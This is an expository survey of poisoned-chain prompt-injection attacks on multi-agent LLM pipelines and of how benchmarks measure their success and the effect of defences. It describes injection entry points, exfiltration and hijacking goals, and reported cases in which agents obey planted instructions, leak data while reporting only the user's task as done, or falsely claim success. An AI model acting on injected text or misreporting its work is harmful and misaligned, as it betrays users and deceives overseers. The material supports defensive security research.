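# Poisoned-chain attacks on multi-step language model pipelines and how their success rates are measured

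## How corrupted output travels through a pipeline

A poisoned-chain attack targets software that runs language models in several steps, each working from the output of another. The attacker corrupts the output of one step, and later steps carry the corruption forward until it changes what the system does. The attacker does not need access to the final step. For example, someone who can edit a web page that the first step reads may be able to alter an email that the last step sends. Researchers test systems on fixed collections of attacked tasks, and the share of attacks that a defence appears to stop varies a good deal between collections.

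### Agents, pipelines and handoffs

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model with a role and tools, such as a web browser or an email account, that acts on instructions and passes on its output. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's work as a loop in which it plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. They don't use the word "agent" for systems without such a loop, such as a fixed sequence of model calls. Here, "pipeline" means any arrangement of several model steps or agents in which the output of one is the input of another, so it covers systems with and without the loop.

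An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIArena*, a collection of tests for systems of this kind, give a compact formal version. An agent has a model π, a role P, a memory M and tools T. When it receives an instruction I, it produces a message

m = π(I, P, M, T)

and the message goes to whichever agents come next. The handoff is the point at which m stops being one agent's output and becomes another's input. Commercial products already work this way. An and colleagues mention Cursor, a programming tool in which one agent plans, another writes the code and a third reviews it. In the simplest pipelines the next agent sees only m. It does not see the page or file from which the previous agent worked, so it cannot tell a faithful message from a corrupted one by going back to the original.

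### A three-step illustration

Suppose a town library runs three agents in sequence: a reader, a summariser and a sender. The reader passes on the text of a book supplier's public web page, the summariser turns it into a short note about new titles, and the sender emails the note to the head librarian. Someone who can edit the supplier's page plants a request in it to send a copy of the note to an outside address as well.

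The reader passes on the whole page, including the request. The summariser shortens the page to a paragraph and may well drop the request, which ends the attack. If it keeps the request, its note contains a list of books and a second recipient. The sender receives only this note, not the supplier's page. The note comes from the usual step and gives two addresses, so the sender writes to both, and the librarian still receives a good list of new books.

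Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, built a test pipeline similar to this one. One agent reads a web page or document and stores a summary in shared memory, and a second agent reads the memory and sends a report. The attacker controls only the content that the pipeline reads, and has no access to the models, their standing instructions or the software that runs them. The attacker wants the pipeline to send an unauthorised report while still completing its ordinary task. In one compromised run from a related test, the pipeline sent the proper report to the supervisor at the second step and the attacker's report at the third, so checking only that the supervisor's report had arrived would have missed the attack.

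### Why later steps trust earlier ones

A step is trusting if it acts on its input without checking where the input came from or whether it is true. This happens partly because a language model receives both instructions and data as text and does not inherently distinguish them, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Developers can mark some text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

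Injected instructions are harder to block in a pipeline because agents often need to send each other legitimate instructions. A planner, for example, has to tell workers what to do, so a designer cannot simply tell every agent to ignore requests from its peers. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) points out that attacks on multi-agent systems cross the same trust boundaries that make legitimate coordination possible.

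Many designs also don't compare answers. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) considers an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among sub-agents and collects their results. If the orchestrator accepts any single result without consulting the rest, whoever controls that result controls the pipeline's answer. Language models express wrong results as confidently as right ones, so tone doesn't reveal the error. The paper reports this failure pattern in 78 recorded runs, 53.1% of those examined. In the run it quotes, however, an orchestrator planned four retrieval steps and then gave a final answer without carrying out any of them. That is good evidence that pipelines accept unverified results, but weaker evidence about how easily an attacker could supply one.

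An agent may treat a message as coming from the billing agent because it arrived where that agent's messages usually arrive, or because it names that agent as the sender. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on a year of the company's own attack exercises, describes compromised agents that claim a false identity or inflated permissions to an orchestrator that does not verify them. For high-risk uses, Microsoft recommends cryptographic proof of identity rather than relying on an agent's position in the workflow. Trust can also build up over time. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, gives the example of a procurement agent that has broad access to a company's finances and whose outputs other agents come to rely on. An attacker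 who compromises a minor tool that the procurement agent uses inherits the agent's privileges, and the resulting payments look legitimate in the logs.

Safety training does not necessarily protect a model against harmful requests from other agents. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) found that models which refused a harmful request from a user or a document carried it out when a peer agent made it. They tested models available in mid-2025, so the result illustrates the weakness but does not measure it in current systems.

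### Instructions, false statements and honest errors

Corrupted output can carry either an instruction or a false claim down a pipeline. In the library example, the planted request was an instruction, and the attack worked because a later agent obeyed it. Suppose instead that the attacker changes the supplier's page to say that the warehouse will close for all of March. The summariser repeats the claim, and the sender marks its email as urgent so that the librarian can order early. Each agent has followed only its usual instructions, but has worked from a false claim.

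Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, define this second case in terms of an "atomic falsehood", a single minimal claim that is wrong by the standard of the task. It may contradict the facts or lack support in the evidence available to the agent. A later agent adopts the falsehood when its output commits the agent to the claim, either explicitly or implicitly. The commitment is implicit if the agent's conclusion or action would no longer stand once the claim was removed from its input. The urgent email passes this test even if it never mentions the warehouse. Repeating the claim is not enough to count as adoption, since an agent may quote it in order to reject it.

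The distinction affects what a defence can catch. A filter that looks for text resembling a command could detect the first version of the library attack but not the second, which requires knowing or checking the supplier's real dates. An instruction can also turn into false information as it passes through the pipeline. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) noted in *Not what you've signed up for* that planted instructions could make a model summarise a document wrongly. If a summariser obeys such an instruction, the note it hands on may contain only the false summary, leaving no instruction for a later command filter to detect.

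Accidental errors spread by the same route. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a scenario in which overloaded agents begin to fail, one of them invents an output, and the agents downstream accept it as true. Xie and colleagues use the same model of spread for errors that arise inside a system and errors planted from outside, because in both cases later agents cite and reuse the claim until it looks like consensus. Greshake and colleagues mention that in early 2023, before agents were in wide use, search chatbots cited one another's misinformation without any attacker's involvement.

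A poisoned-chain attack differs from an ordinary error in where the corruption came from, and the source is often invisible in the final output. If the librarian's email gives the wrong date, the attacker may have planted it or the summariser may have misread the page. A researcher who counts every wrong answer as a successful attack will count some mistakes that the pipeline would have made anyway.

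### Entry points and goals

An and colleagues examine each part of an agent and identify three places where corrupted content can enter: the inputs, which include memory and tool descriptions; the agent's profile, which is the text that sets its role; and the messages between agents. Counting memory and tool descriptions separately from other inputs gives five entry points, and an attacker needs quite different things to exploit each one.

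| Entry point | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Document | Publish or send something that the pipeline will read, such as a web page, an email or a PDF |
| Tool result | Influence what a tool returns, or the description from which an agent learns how to use it |
| Stored memory | Get a corrupted record saved, so that an agent retrieves it in a later task |
| Role description | Supply or edit the standing instructions of one agent |
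| Message between agents | Alter text on its way from one agent to the next |

Documents require the least from an attacker. Greshake and colleagues distinguished passive delivery, in which the attacker leaves content where a search is likely to find it, from active delivery, such as an email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. In Microsoft's exercises, such outside content was the most reliable way into a system. The exercises often combined it with memory. One successful injection can leave a record that the agent carries into later sessions, even after the original page has disappeared. Tool descriptions raise a related difficulty, since an agent may take them from a public registry, and a compromised description can change the agent's behaviour without any change to the program's code.

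The last two rows assume a stronger attacker. In the tests by An and colleagues, an attacker who corrupts a role description is in effect the provider of one of the agents, and one who corrupts messages can interfere with communication inside the system. Both are plausible when the agents belong to different organisations, because no single organisation can then inspect or control the whole pipeline. Reid and colleagues expect this arrangement to become more common. But the owner of a closed, in-house pipeline can learn little from a high success rate for an attacker who writes an agent's role.

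An and colleagues sort their tests by three attacker goals. Hijacking makes the system do something other than what the user asked, as when the library's sender writes to a stranger. Disruption spoils the task, for example when the list of books is wrong or the agents fail to coordinate and never finish. Exfiltration gets confidential information out, for instance if the sender attached the library's membership records. The categories overlap, since leaking data usually involves hijacking an agent with access to it. Disruption shows up as a failed task, but hijacking and exfiltration can leave the task intact. The attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, therefore depends on which goal the testers had in mind.

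### Origins and names

Prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions, became known in September 2022. At first the attacker was usually the user. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. They demonstrated it against Bing's chat service and against applications they had built on GPT-4. They also warned that injected text could spread through assistants that both read and send email, or through memory shared by several applications.

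In *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks*, Donato Capitella of the security firm WithSecure used a demonstration program that chains several model calls to rewrite a user's query, route it, generate a structured answer and summarise that answer. Ordinary test attacks often seemed to fail against it. In one case, the attack had taken over the first call, but that call's output was so malformed that the next call could not read it, and the program stopped with an error. A tester who looked only at the end of the chain would have concluded that the first step was secure.

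Lee and Tiwari (2024) next studied separate agents in *Prompt Infection* and showed that a compromised agent could pass an attack on to peers that never see outside content. In their version, the planted text copies itself from agent to agent, so they compared it to a computer virus. They ran the experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long since superseded.

In July 2025 Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, gave the name "agent cascading injection" to attacks that start at one agent and compromise others that trust its output. They liken it to a supply-chain attack, in which the intruder corrupts a component that other firms build into their products. Their definition comes with a simple model. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that agent j fails to reject a malicious input from a compromised agent i. Then

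P(j is compromised) = 1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

where the product runs over all the compromised agents whose output j accepts. If every p is one half, an agent with one compromised source falls half the time, and an agent with two falls three quarters of the time. In a straight line of three agents whose first is already compromised, the attack reaches the third only a quarter of the time, because it has to survive two handoffs in a row. Sharma and colleagues call the model idealised. It treats the attempts as independent, and the real values of p are a matter for experiment. They note that a summary along the way may dilute the malicious text, or may reword it into something that a later filter does not recognise.

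*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) arranges known incidents by date and finds that attacks in 2023 had two or three stages, while later ones had as many as five. These are stages of an intrusion, such as gaining entry or stealing data, and may not correspond to steps in a pipeline.

The literature has not settled on one name for these attacks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), from a foundation that publishes widely used security guidance, covers parts of the class in separate entries on memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures. "Poisoned chain" describes the whole class, meaning any attack in which corrupted intermediate output steers later steps, whether or not the text copies itself and whether it is a command or a false claim. Such an attack does not require several agents. Capitella's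 program made repeated calls to one model, and Microsoft reports attacks in which data from early in a session biases the same agent's later steps. *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, however, presents its failure pattern as one that cannot occur in a single-model system.

Papers that use different names for the attack also define success differently. Sharma and colleagues count an attack as successful if it compromises at least one agent beyond the first. For most of the attacks they tested, Lee and Tiwari required the final agent to produce the malicious output while keeping the planted text hidden. An attack that corrupts the second of five agents but leaves the fifth behaving normally would succeed under Sharma and colleagues' definition and fail under Lee and Tiwari's.

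## How a test case is built and scored

To compare systems, researchers must decide in advance what each attack is meant to achieve and what counts as success. They write these decisions into a test case, which a program can run against many models and defences.

### The parts of a test case

A test case for a poisoned-chain attack has six parts. The library pipeline described earlier could supply all of them.

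| Part | In the library example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task | Email the head librarian a note about the supplier's new titles |
| Pipeline | A reader, a summariser and a sender, each working only from the previous agent's output |
| Entry point | The supplier's web page |
| Attacker's goal | Get a copy of the note sent to an outside address |
| Task check | The librarian has received a note listing the right titles |
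| Goal check | The outbox holds a message to the outside address |

Designers usually write the ordinary tasks and the attacker's goals as two lists and then combine them, so two short lists yield a large suite. But a case can run without an error message and still measure nothing. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, sets three conditions for a valid case. The planted text must reach the agent, the agent must be able to complete the ordinary task in the test environment, and the goal check must respond to the attacker's action but not to legitimate ones. In one suite Shaw audited, 39 of the 43 planted texts never reached the agent, yet the suite counted all 43 runs as attacks.

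### Three suites for single agents

The usual design comes from three suites published in 2024. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user tasks with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. In each case, the user asks for something that outsiders can edit, such as a product review or a shared note. The researchers assume that the agent has called the right tool to fetch it, give the agent an invented result containing the planted instruction, and look at what it does next. If the goal is to unlock the user's front door, the attack succeeds when the agent calls the tool that unlocks it. If the goal is to steal data, the agent must call the tool that retrieves the data, which GPT-4 makes up, and then send the data to the attacker.

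GPT-4 drafted the attacker instructions, and about 30% of the drafts lacked a detail that the harmful tool needed. An agent would have asked for the missing detail, and its question would have looked like resistance, so Zhan and colleagues corrected these drafts by hand. The suite still does not measure utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. As *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, this makes it impossible to see how much a defence interferes with ordinary work. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect security score.

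Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, replaced the invented tool results with a working simulation. It has four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each keeps a record of its state, such as the contents of an inbox or a calendar, which the agent's tools can read and change. The agent has to work out for itself which tools to call, and some tasks need as many as 18 calls. There are 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, paired within each environment:

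(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 cases

Each user task comes with a reference sequence of tool calls, which helps the designers place the planted text where the agent will look. After the run, short programs inspect the environment to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it reached the attacker's goal. AgentDojo also runs each attacker goal on its own, as if the user had asked for it. If an agent can't send a calendar to an outside server when its user asks, failing to do so under attack doesn't show that it resisted the attack. The suite has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

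AgentDojo and InjecAgent both plant text in what tools return. *Agent Security Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds attacks through the user's prompt, stored memory and the agent's role description. It has ten agents for fields such as finance and medicine, with five ordinary tasks each, and 400 attack tools, each with a matching goal. The tools are stand-ins that take no parameters and always return the same text. An attack succeeds if the agent calls the attack tool, and an ordinary task succeeds if the agent calls every tool on the task's list. This makes the results stable, but an agent can pass without showing that it could use a tool correctly. The attacker in Agent Security Bench can also add a malicious tool to the agent's toolkit, whereas in AgentDojo the attacker has to misuse tools that the agent already has for its work.

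### What a chain adds

All three suites test one agent at a time, so their cases have no handoffs. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) revised AgentDojo's user tasks and dropped some that never succeeded. It rebuilt the remaining 84 for two agents, a planner that breaks the task into steps and an executor that carries them out.

The rebuilding required decisions that a single-agent case does not. Dong and colleagues had to write a role for each agent and decide which tools each could use. They also had to decide whether the agents would remember earlier steps and, if so, whether they would share one memory. Finally, they had to choose where the planted text would enter. They tested placing it in the planner's first input, the planner's instructions to the executor, the executor's report back, and each agent's role description.

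Attack success depended heavily on which handoff was poisoned, even though the tasks and goals were the same throughout. With GPT-5-mini as planner and GPT-5-nano as executor, attacks aimed at a harmful action succeeded 82% of the time through the planner's first input, 61% through the instructions to the executor and 76% through the report back. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles, the figures were 89%, 85% and 78%, so attacks through the instructions succeeded more often than attacks through the report, the reverse of the GPT-5 result. A success rate for a chain therefore means little unless the test case specifies which handoff was attacked.

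It should also name the arrangement of agents. *CASPIAN* (2026), which tests a monitor for attacks that spread between agents, draws 727 scenarios from two existing suites and runs each on four multi-agent frameworks, producing 2,908 records to score. Either number could be reported as the size of the test. An and colleagues also account for how far the corrupted agent is from the final answer.

Some goals also need new checks. Dong and colleagues include attacks meant to waste the system's resources, which succeed if the run times out or exceeds its retry limit. They left these attacks out of their handoff tests because injecting text lengthens a run and adds retries whatever the text asks for, so delays caused by the test itself would have been counted as successful attacks.

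### Kinds of judge

The judge is whatever applies the goal check to decide whether the attack succeeded. The simplest kind searches the output for an exact piece of text, such as the attacker's email address. This takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same output, but it cannot distinguish mentioning an instruction from obeying it. Zhan and colleagues describe failed attacks in which the agent treated the planted instruction as ordinary content in a note and read it back to the user. A text search would count these as successes. It can also miss a real success that uses different words. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it should refuse. For one technique, text matching found no successes on any model, while another judge gave a success rate as high as 43%.

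A second kind of judge checks what changed in the environment, such as whether an email went out or money left the account, rather than what the agent wrote. AgentDojo works this way. The check is objective, but it counts only the outcome its designer specified. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives the example of an agent that obeys the attacker but misspells the address, which AgentDojo records as a failed attack. One of the attacker's goals in AgentDojo's travel tests requires the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to email out the user's personal information. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but the recorded success rate for the goal was zero.

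A check can also be too loose. Shaw rescored 258 attacked runs under two rules. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's target tool counted as success, and 1.2% when the agent also had to use the tool as the attacker intended, for instance with the attacker's address. In most of the apparent successes, the agent was using a database or email tool for the user's own task.

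Environment checks are less useful when the attacker's goal is a false statement, because the attack may change only the text of the answer. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of agents that analyse databases, counts an attack meant to mislead as successful if the figure the agent reports is within 10% of the target figure. The paper argues that a figure this close is enough to flip a later decision, but a different threshold would give a different success rate from the same runs.

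The third kind of judge is another language model, which reads a record of the run and gives a verdict. It can recognise a paraphrase or a partial success that no one wrote a rule for. In *LivePI* (2026), GPT-5.3 receives the attacker's goal, the full record and any evidence from the environment, then judges separately whether the agent followed the attacker's instructions and whether it achieved the goal. In the case of the misspelled address, it could find that the agent followed the instructions but did not achieve the goal. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a model as the judge because an injection good enough to take over the agent might also take over the judge.

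A language model judge's verdicts can differ considerably from those of a rule, even when nobody attacks the judge. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scored attacks on 19 models in both ways. The average success rate was 19.6% according to a language model and 15.4% according to programs that looked for concrete traces, such as a changed credential. The language model's rate was higher than the programs' rate for some models and lower for others. It was 29.9% for Llama 3.2 3B and 12.6% for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 looked much safer. The programs reversed that order, with 16.2% for Llama 3.2 3B and 19.6% for GPT-5.4.

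Nguyen and colleagues compared the language model's verdicts with those of people using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The single judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.53 and tended to miss successful attacks. A committee of three models from different companies scored 0.92. *VPI-Bench* (2025) also tested majority voting. On 100 records of agents operating computers, the majority verdict matched human labels 98% of the time on whether the agent had attempted a task and 95% on whether it had completed it.

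*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by contrast, finds from 6,642 human labels that automatic judges of jailbreaks often do little better than chance, mostly because they call harmless answers harmful. But people labelled only answers that an automatic judge had already marked as harmful, and these are harder to judge than a usual sample. It is also easier to tell whether an agent sent an email than whether a paragraph is harmful. The result is a good reason to check automatic judges against human labels, but it does not show that judges of agents' actions are equally poor.

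The task check needs the same care, since agents sometimes report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines a suite of tasks in personal apps, where the state of a database shows whether the agent did the work. Agents designed to announce that they had finished falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Typically, the agent read the data, changed nothing and announced that it was done. Language models acting as judges tended to accept such claims when the run was long and complicated. A judge that reads only the last agent's message would be an especially poor check on a pipeline.

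### The rates as formulas

The verdicts from the two checks give three rates. Suppose that a suite has N attacked runs. For run i, let aᵢ be 1 if the attacker's goal was reached and 0 if not, and let uᵢ be 1 if the ordinary task was completed and 0 if not. Suppose also that the system attempts M ordinary tasks with no attack present, and let bⱼ be 1 if it completes task j. Then

attack success rate = (1/N) Σ aᵢ

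benign utility = (1/M) Σ bⱼ

utility under attack = (1/N) Σ uᵢ

Researchers differ on which runs they count in N. Weaker models often produce output that a program cannot interpret, and Zhan and colleagues exclude those runs from their main success rate. If 40 of 100 runs were unusable and 15 of the other 60 were successful attacks, the attack success rate would be 25% by their method and 15% if every run were counted.

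Utility under attack has more than one definition. The formula above gives credit for every completed task. Debenedetti and colleagues require the agent to complete the task "without any adversarial side effects", so a run in which the attacker also succeeds earns no credit. *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives a task a score of 1 if any attack reached its goal while leaving the user's task intact, or if every attack failed and the agent completed the user's task. A high value under this definition could mean either that the agent is robust or that attackers can use it without anyone noticing.

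### Two meanings of "prevented"

Suppose that researchers run 100 attacks on a system. Without a defence 20 of them succeed, and with the defence 2 succeed. There are two common ways to turn these numbers into a prevention rate. One is the share of attacks that failed against the defended system:

1 − 0.02 = 98%

The other is the reduction from the undefended rate:

(0.20 − 0.02) / 0.20 = 90%

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The 98% is the share of attacks that fail against the defended system, including those that would have failed without the defence. By the same measure, the undefended system already "prevents" 80% of attacks. The 90% is the reduction in successful attacks due to the defence.

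Zhang and colleagues calculate a combined score by multiplying the share of attacks that failed by benign utility. A high share of failed attacks can be misleading by itself. Of the 13 models they tested, Mixtral 8x7B had the lowest attack success rate, 19%, so 81% of attacks failed. But it also completed none of its ordinary tasks, so its combined score was zero.

Published results show the same gap between the two calculations. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, reports a test of several guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks, with two fixed attacks per task. Nguyen and colleagues tested explicit instructions to ignore planted commands, using cases they had chosen because undefended agents did badly on them.

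| Test | Undefended attack success | Defended attack success | Share of attacks that failed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 20% | 2% | 98% | 90% |
| *CT0*, one guard | 25% | 6.3% | 93.8% | 75% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, explicit instructions | 58.2% | 14.3% | 85.7% | 75.4% |

The two real defences removed about three quarters of the successful attacks. The guard in *CT0* has a higher share of failed attacks only because fewer attacks worked without it. Neither measure shows that this guard also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 23 of 32 to 13. Another guard in the same test let through 2 of the 64 attacks instead of 4, and the agent still completed 22 tasks.

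The reduction is a weak measure when few attacks succeed without a defence. In Shaw's tests, one of 43 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-terra with no defence. A defence that limited the agent's choice of tools stopped that attack, so the 100% reduction rests on a single run. No attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B even without a defence, so calculating the reduction would mean dividing by zero.

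### When the task and the attack both succeed

When the library's sender writes to both the librarian and a stranger, the task check still passes, because it tests only whether the librarian received a good note.

Nguyen and colleagues' results for GPT-5 show how often an attack can succeed while the agent still completes the user's task. Their language-model judge scored the attack as successful in 26.3% of runs and the user's task as completed in 94.3%. Since the task failed in only 5.7% of runs, both must have happened in at least 20.6% of all runs (26.3 minus 5.7), or more than three quarters of the successful attacks. The researchers interpret the records as showing that GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a necessary part of the task. GPT-5 completed 94.3% of tasks under attack and 92.5% without one, so a tester who measured only task completion would have seen no sign of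 the attacks.

The user may see no sign of the attack. In the one attack that succeeded against GPT-5.6-terra, Shaw found that the agent sent the data out and then reported only that it had completed the user's task.

Attacks meant to spoil the task make the task check fail, but the pipeline's own mistakes do too. To count only the attacker's successes, the tester has to design the goal check to detect the specific false claim the attacker planted, such as the March closure of the supplier's warehouse. The tester also has to run the same task without the attack to see how often that claim appears anyway.

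## The case for a shared test suite

Anyone who tests a defence against poisoned-chain attacks has to choose a pipeline, a set of tasks, some attacks and a judge. Most research groups choose their own, so their results are hard to compare. One proposed remedy is for the whole field to use the same systems, attacks and scoring rules.

### Why home-made tests are hard to compare

Suppose one group reports that attacks succeed 5% of the time against its filter, and another group reports 15% against a different filter. The first filter may be better, but the first group may also have used weaker attacks, a longer pipeline or a judge that misses partial successes. A reader cannot tell how much each of these factors contributed to the gap. More studies of the same kind would not resolve this, because each would use a new pipeline.

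Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, write that most studies of defences for multi-agent systems test one defence against one type of attack in an environment built for the purpose. They think researchers have enough ideas about possible threats but lack reusable tools for testing them. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems and found that only 32 give information about the models and only 18 state exactly how many agents took part. Thirteen calculate an attack success rate, but they count different events, so their rates cannot be ranked against each other. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about safety tests for agents in general.

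Home-made tests also let the designers of a defence choose what it is tested on. Geng, Yin and colleagues report in *PIArena* that many defences against prompt injection looked effective when their designers first reported them but later proved weak on other datasets and attacks. This can happen without bad faith, because people who design a filter with certain attacks in mind will naturally test it on those attacks.

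An and colleagues found that a small difference between tests can greatly change an attack's success rate. They ran CORBA, a published attack that spreads from agent to agent and uses up the system's resources, on several arrangements of agents. They tested each arrangement with three role descriptions: a fact checker, a mathematician and a software architect who reviews code. In the same arrangement, the attack could succeed almost every time under one description and largely fail under another. No arrangement was consistently safer across the three descriptions.

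Earlier work had mostly compared arrangements, meaning which agents send messages to which. If the wording of a role matters this much, two groups could run the same attack on the same arrangement and reach opposite conclusions. The experiment shows that a diagram of the pipeline is not enough to make a result comparable, but it covers only one attack, so it cannot show how often differences in role wording would lead to opposite conclusions.

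### What ACIArena contains

When Sharma and colleagues named agent cascading injection in 2025, they also called for a common way to measure it. ACIArena, which An and colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), is the most developed attempt so far. Each of its 1,356 cases pairs an ordinary task with one of 28 attacks. The attacks cover the three entry points described earlier (inputs, role descriptions and messages) and the three goals (hijacking, disruption and exfiltration).

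The ordinary tasks come from six existing benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and medicine. An and colleagues left out open-ended work such as creative writing, because it is hard to tell whether an attack or ordinary variation spoiled the result. A language model rated each candidate task, and the researchers kept those that were complex, easy to divide and clearly worded. They reasoned that one uncorrupted agent can often finish an easy task alone, which would hide the damage done by a corrupted one. Using complex tasks helps expose weaknesses, but the resulting rates may not apply to a pipeline that mostly does easy work.

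The choice of attacks affects the rates more directly. An and colleagues selected attacks partly for how well they worked against the six multi-agent systems in the suite, so the success rates describe strong attacks rather than typical ones. A system added later would face attacks chosen for their success against other systems, so it might score better than the original six without being any safer.

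Each run has one malicious agent. An and colleagues take this limit from Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of systems that keep working when some of their parts misbehave. They consider it a stricter test of the attacks than those in studies that allow the attacker several agents. But one agent is half of the agents in the smallest system in the suite and only a sixth of those in the largest.

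The judge checks only the system's final response. For 771 cases, it searches for an exact piece of text, which has the same weaknesses here as in any other suite. For the other 585 cases, all disruption attacks, GPT-4o judges whether the attack spoiled the result. On 50 cases outside the suite, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators 98% of the time. An and colleagues also calculate an index of how far attacks spread inside each system.

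### The same attacks on six systems

An and colleagues ran the suite with GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on coding tasks, the only domain in which they tested all six systems. The last three columns are attack success rates.

| System | Agents | Benign utility | Hijacking | Disruption | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | Assistant, user's proxy, task specifier, critic | 14% | 20% | 59% | 26% |
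| AgentVerse | Role assigner, solver, evaluator, critic | 58% | 48% | 46% | 80% |
| AutoGen | Assistant, user's proxy | 51% | 81% | 91% | 78% |
| Self Consistency | Five solvers, one aggregator | 53% | 95% | 77% | 80% |
| MetaGPT | Product manager, architect, project manager, engineer, tester | 51% | 100% | 89% | 80% |
| LLM Debate | Three debaters, one aggregator | 54% | 100% | 87% | 80% |

Five of the six systems completed a similar share of ordinary tasks, yet hijacking succeeded against them 48% to 100% of the time. Because the attacks and scoring were the same, differences between the systems can account for most of this range, which a reader could not conclude from five separate studies.

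Success rates also varied by type of task. Hijacking succeeded between 7% and 28% of the time on mathematics, far less than on coding. An and colleagues suggest that code is an easy target because an injected instruction can become part of a working program and is hard to spot in a long, complex output. Using a larger model did not help, as GPT-4o-mini had the lowest average attack success rate for all three goals, below both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B.

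Narrower suites would have missed some of these weaknesses. Corrupted inputs were usually the most effective way to hijack a system or extract information from it, while corrupted role descriptions were often better for disruption. Tampering with messages succeeded almost every time in some disruption tests but did not work for exfiltration. A study of message tampering alone could have found the same systems very weak or quite secure, depending on which goal it tested.

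### When a low success rate reflects low ability

CAMEL looks like the safest system in the table against hijacking and exfiltration, but it completed only 14% of the ordinary coding tasks. On medical questions, no hijacking attack against it succeeded, but it answered only 7% correctly without an attack. The other four systems tested on those questions answered between 57% and 70% correctly. An agent that cannot follow its user's instructions will often fail to follow an attacker's too, and An and colleagues conclude that CAMEL may have failed to carry out the injected instructions rather than resisted them.

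If low ability explains the result, CAMEL should lose its advantage when the attacker only wants the task to fail, since failing takes no skill. The evidence is mixed. On medical questions, attacks disrupted CAMEL 31% of the time, compared with 16% to 23% for AgentVerse, Self Consistency and LLM Debate. The pattern was the same on science questions. But CAMEL was the hardest system to disrupt on mathematics, and only AgentVerse was harder to disrupt on coding.

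An and colleagues also partly credit CAMEL's design, in which a critic communicates in only one direction. They think this limits the spread of malicious content. Their results cannot separate the two explanations, but a tester could separate them by adding AgentDojo's control, in which the attacker's goal arrives as an ordinary request.

Low ability can distort a comparison of defences in the same way. A defence that makes a pipeline worse at everything will also reduce the number of successful hijackings.

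### Six defences on the same cases

An and colleagues tested five existing defences and one of their own on coding tasks in AutoGen, AgentVerse and MetaGPT, but they do not say which language model they used for this comparison. With no defence, hijacking succeeded against MetaGPT 79.4% of the time. They report a 100% success rate for GPT-4o-mini, so this comparison probably used GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-7B. The defences can still be compared with one another if the same model ran every test, but readers cannot tell which model the percentages apply to.

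The existing defences work in different ways:

- The detector is a small language model trained to recognise injected text.
- Delimiters mark where untrusted text begins and ends.
- The "sandwich" defence repeats the user's task after the input.
- AGrail uses an agent to run safety checks.
- G-Safeguard studies the pattern of communication and cuts links to agents that it suspects.

These are the results for MetaGPT.

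| Defence | Benign utility | Hijacking | Disruption | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 60.4% |
| Detector | 25.6% | 91.1% | 86.7% | 60.7% |
| Delimiters | 18.9% | 67.2% | 81.8% | 59.8% |
| Sandwich | 51.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| AGrail | 6.7% | 11.7% | 96.9% | 19.8% |
| G-Safeguard | 31.1% | 46.4% | 92.9% | 42.9% |
| ACI-Sentinel (An and colleagues) | 44.4% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 9.8% |

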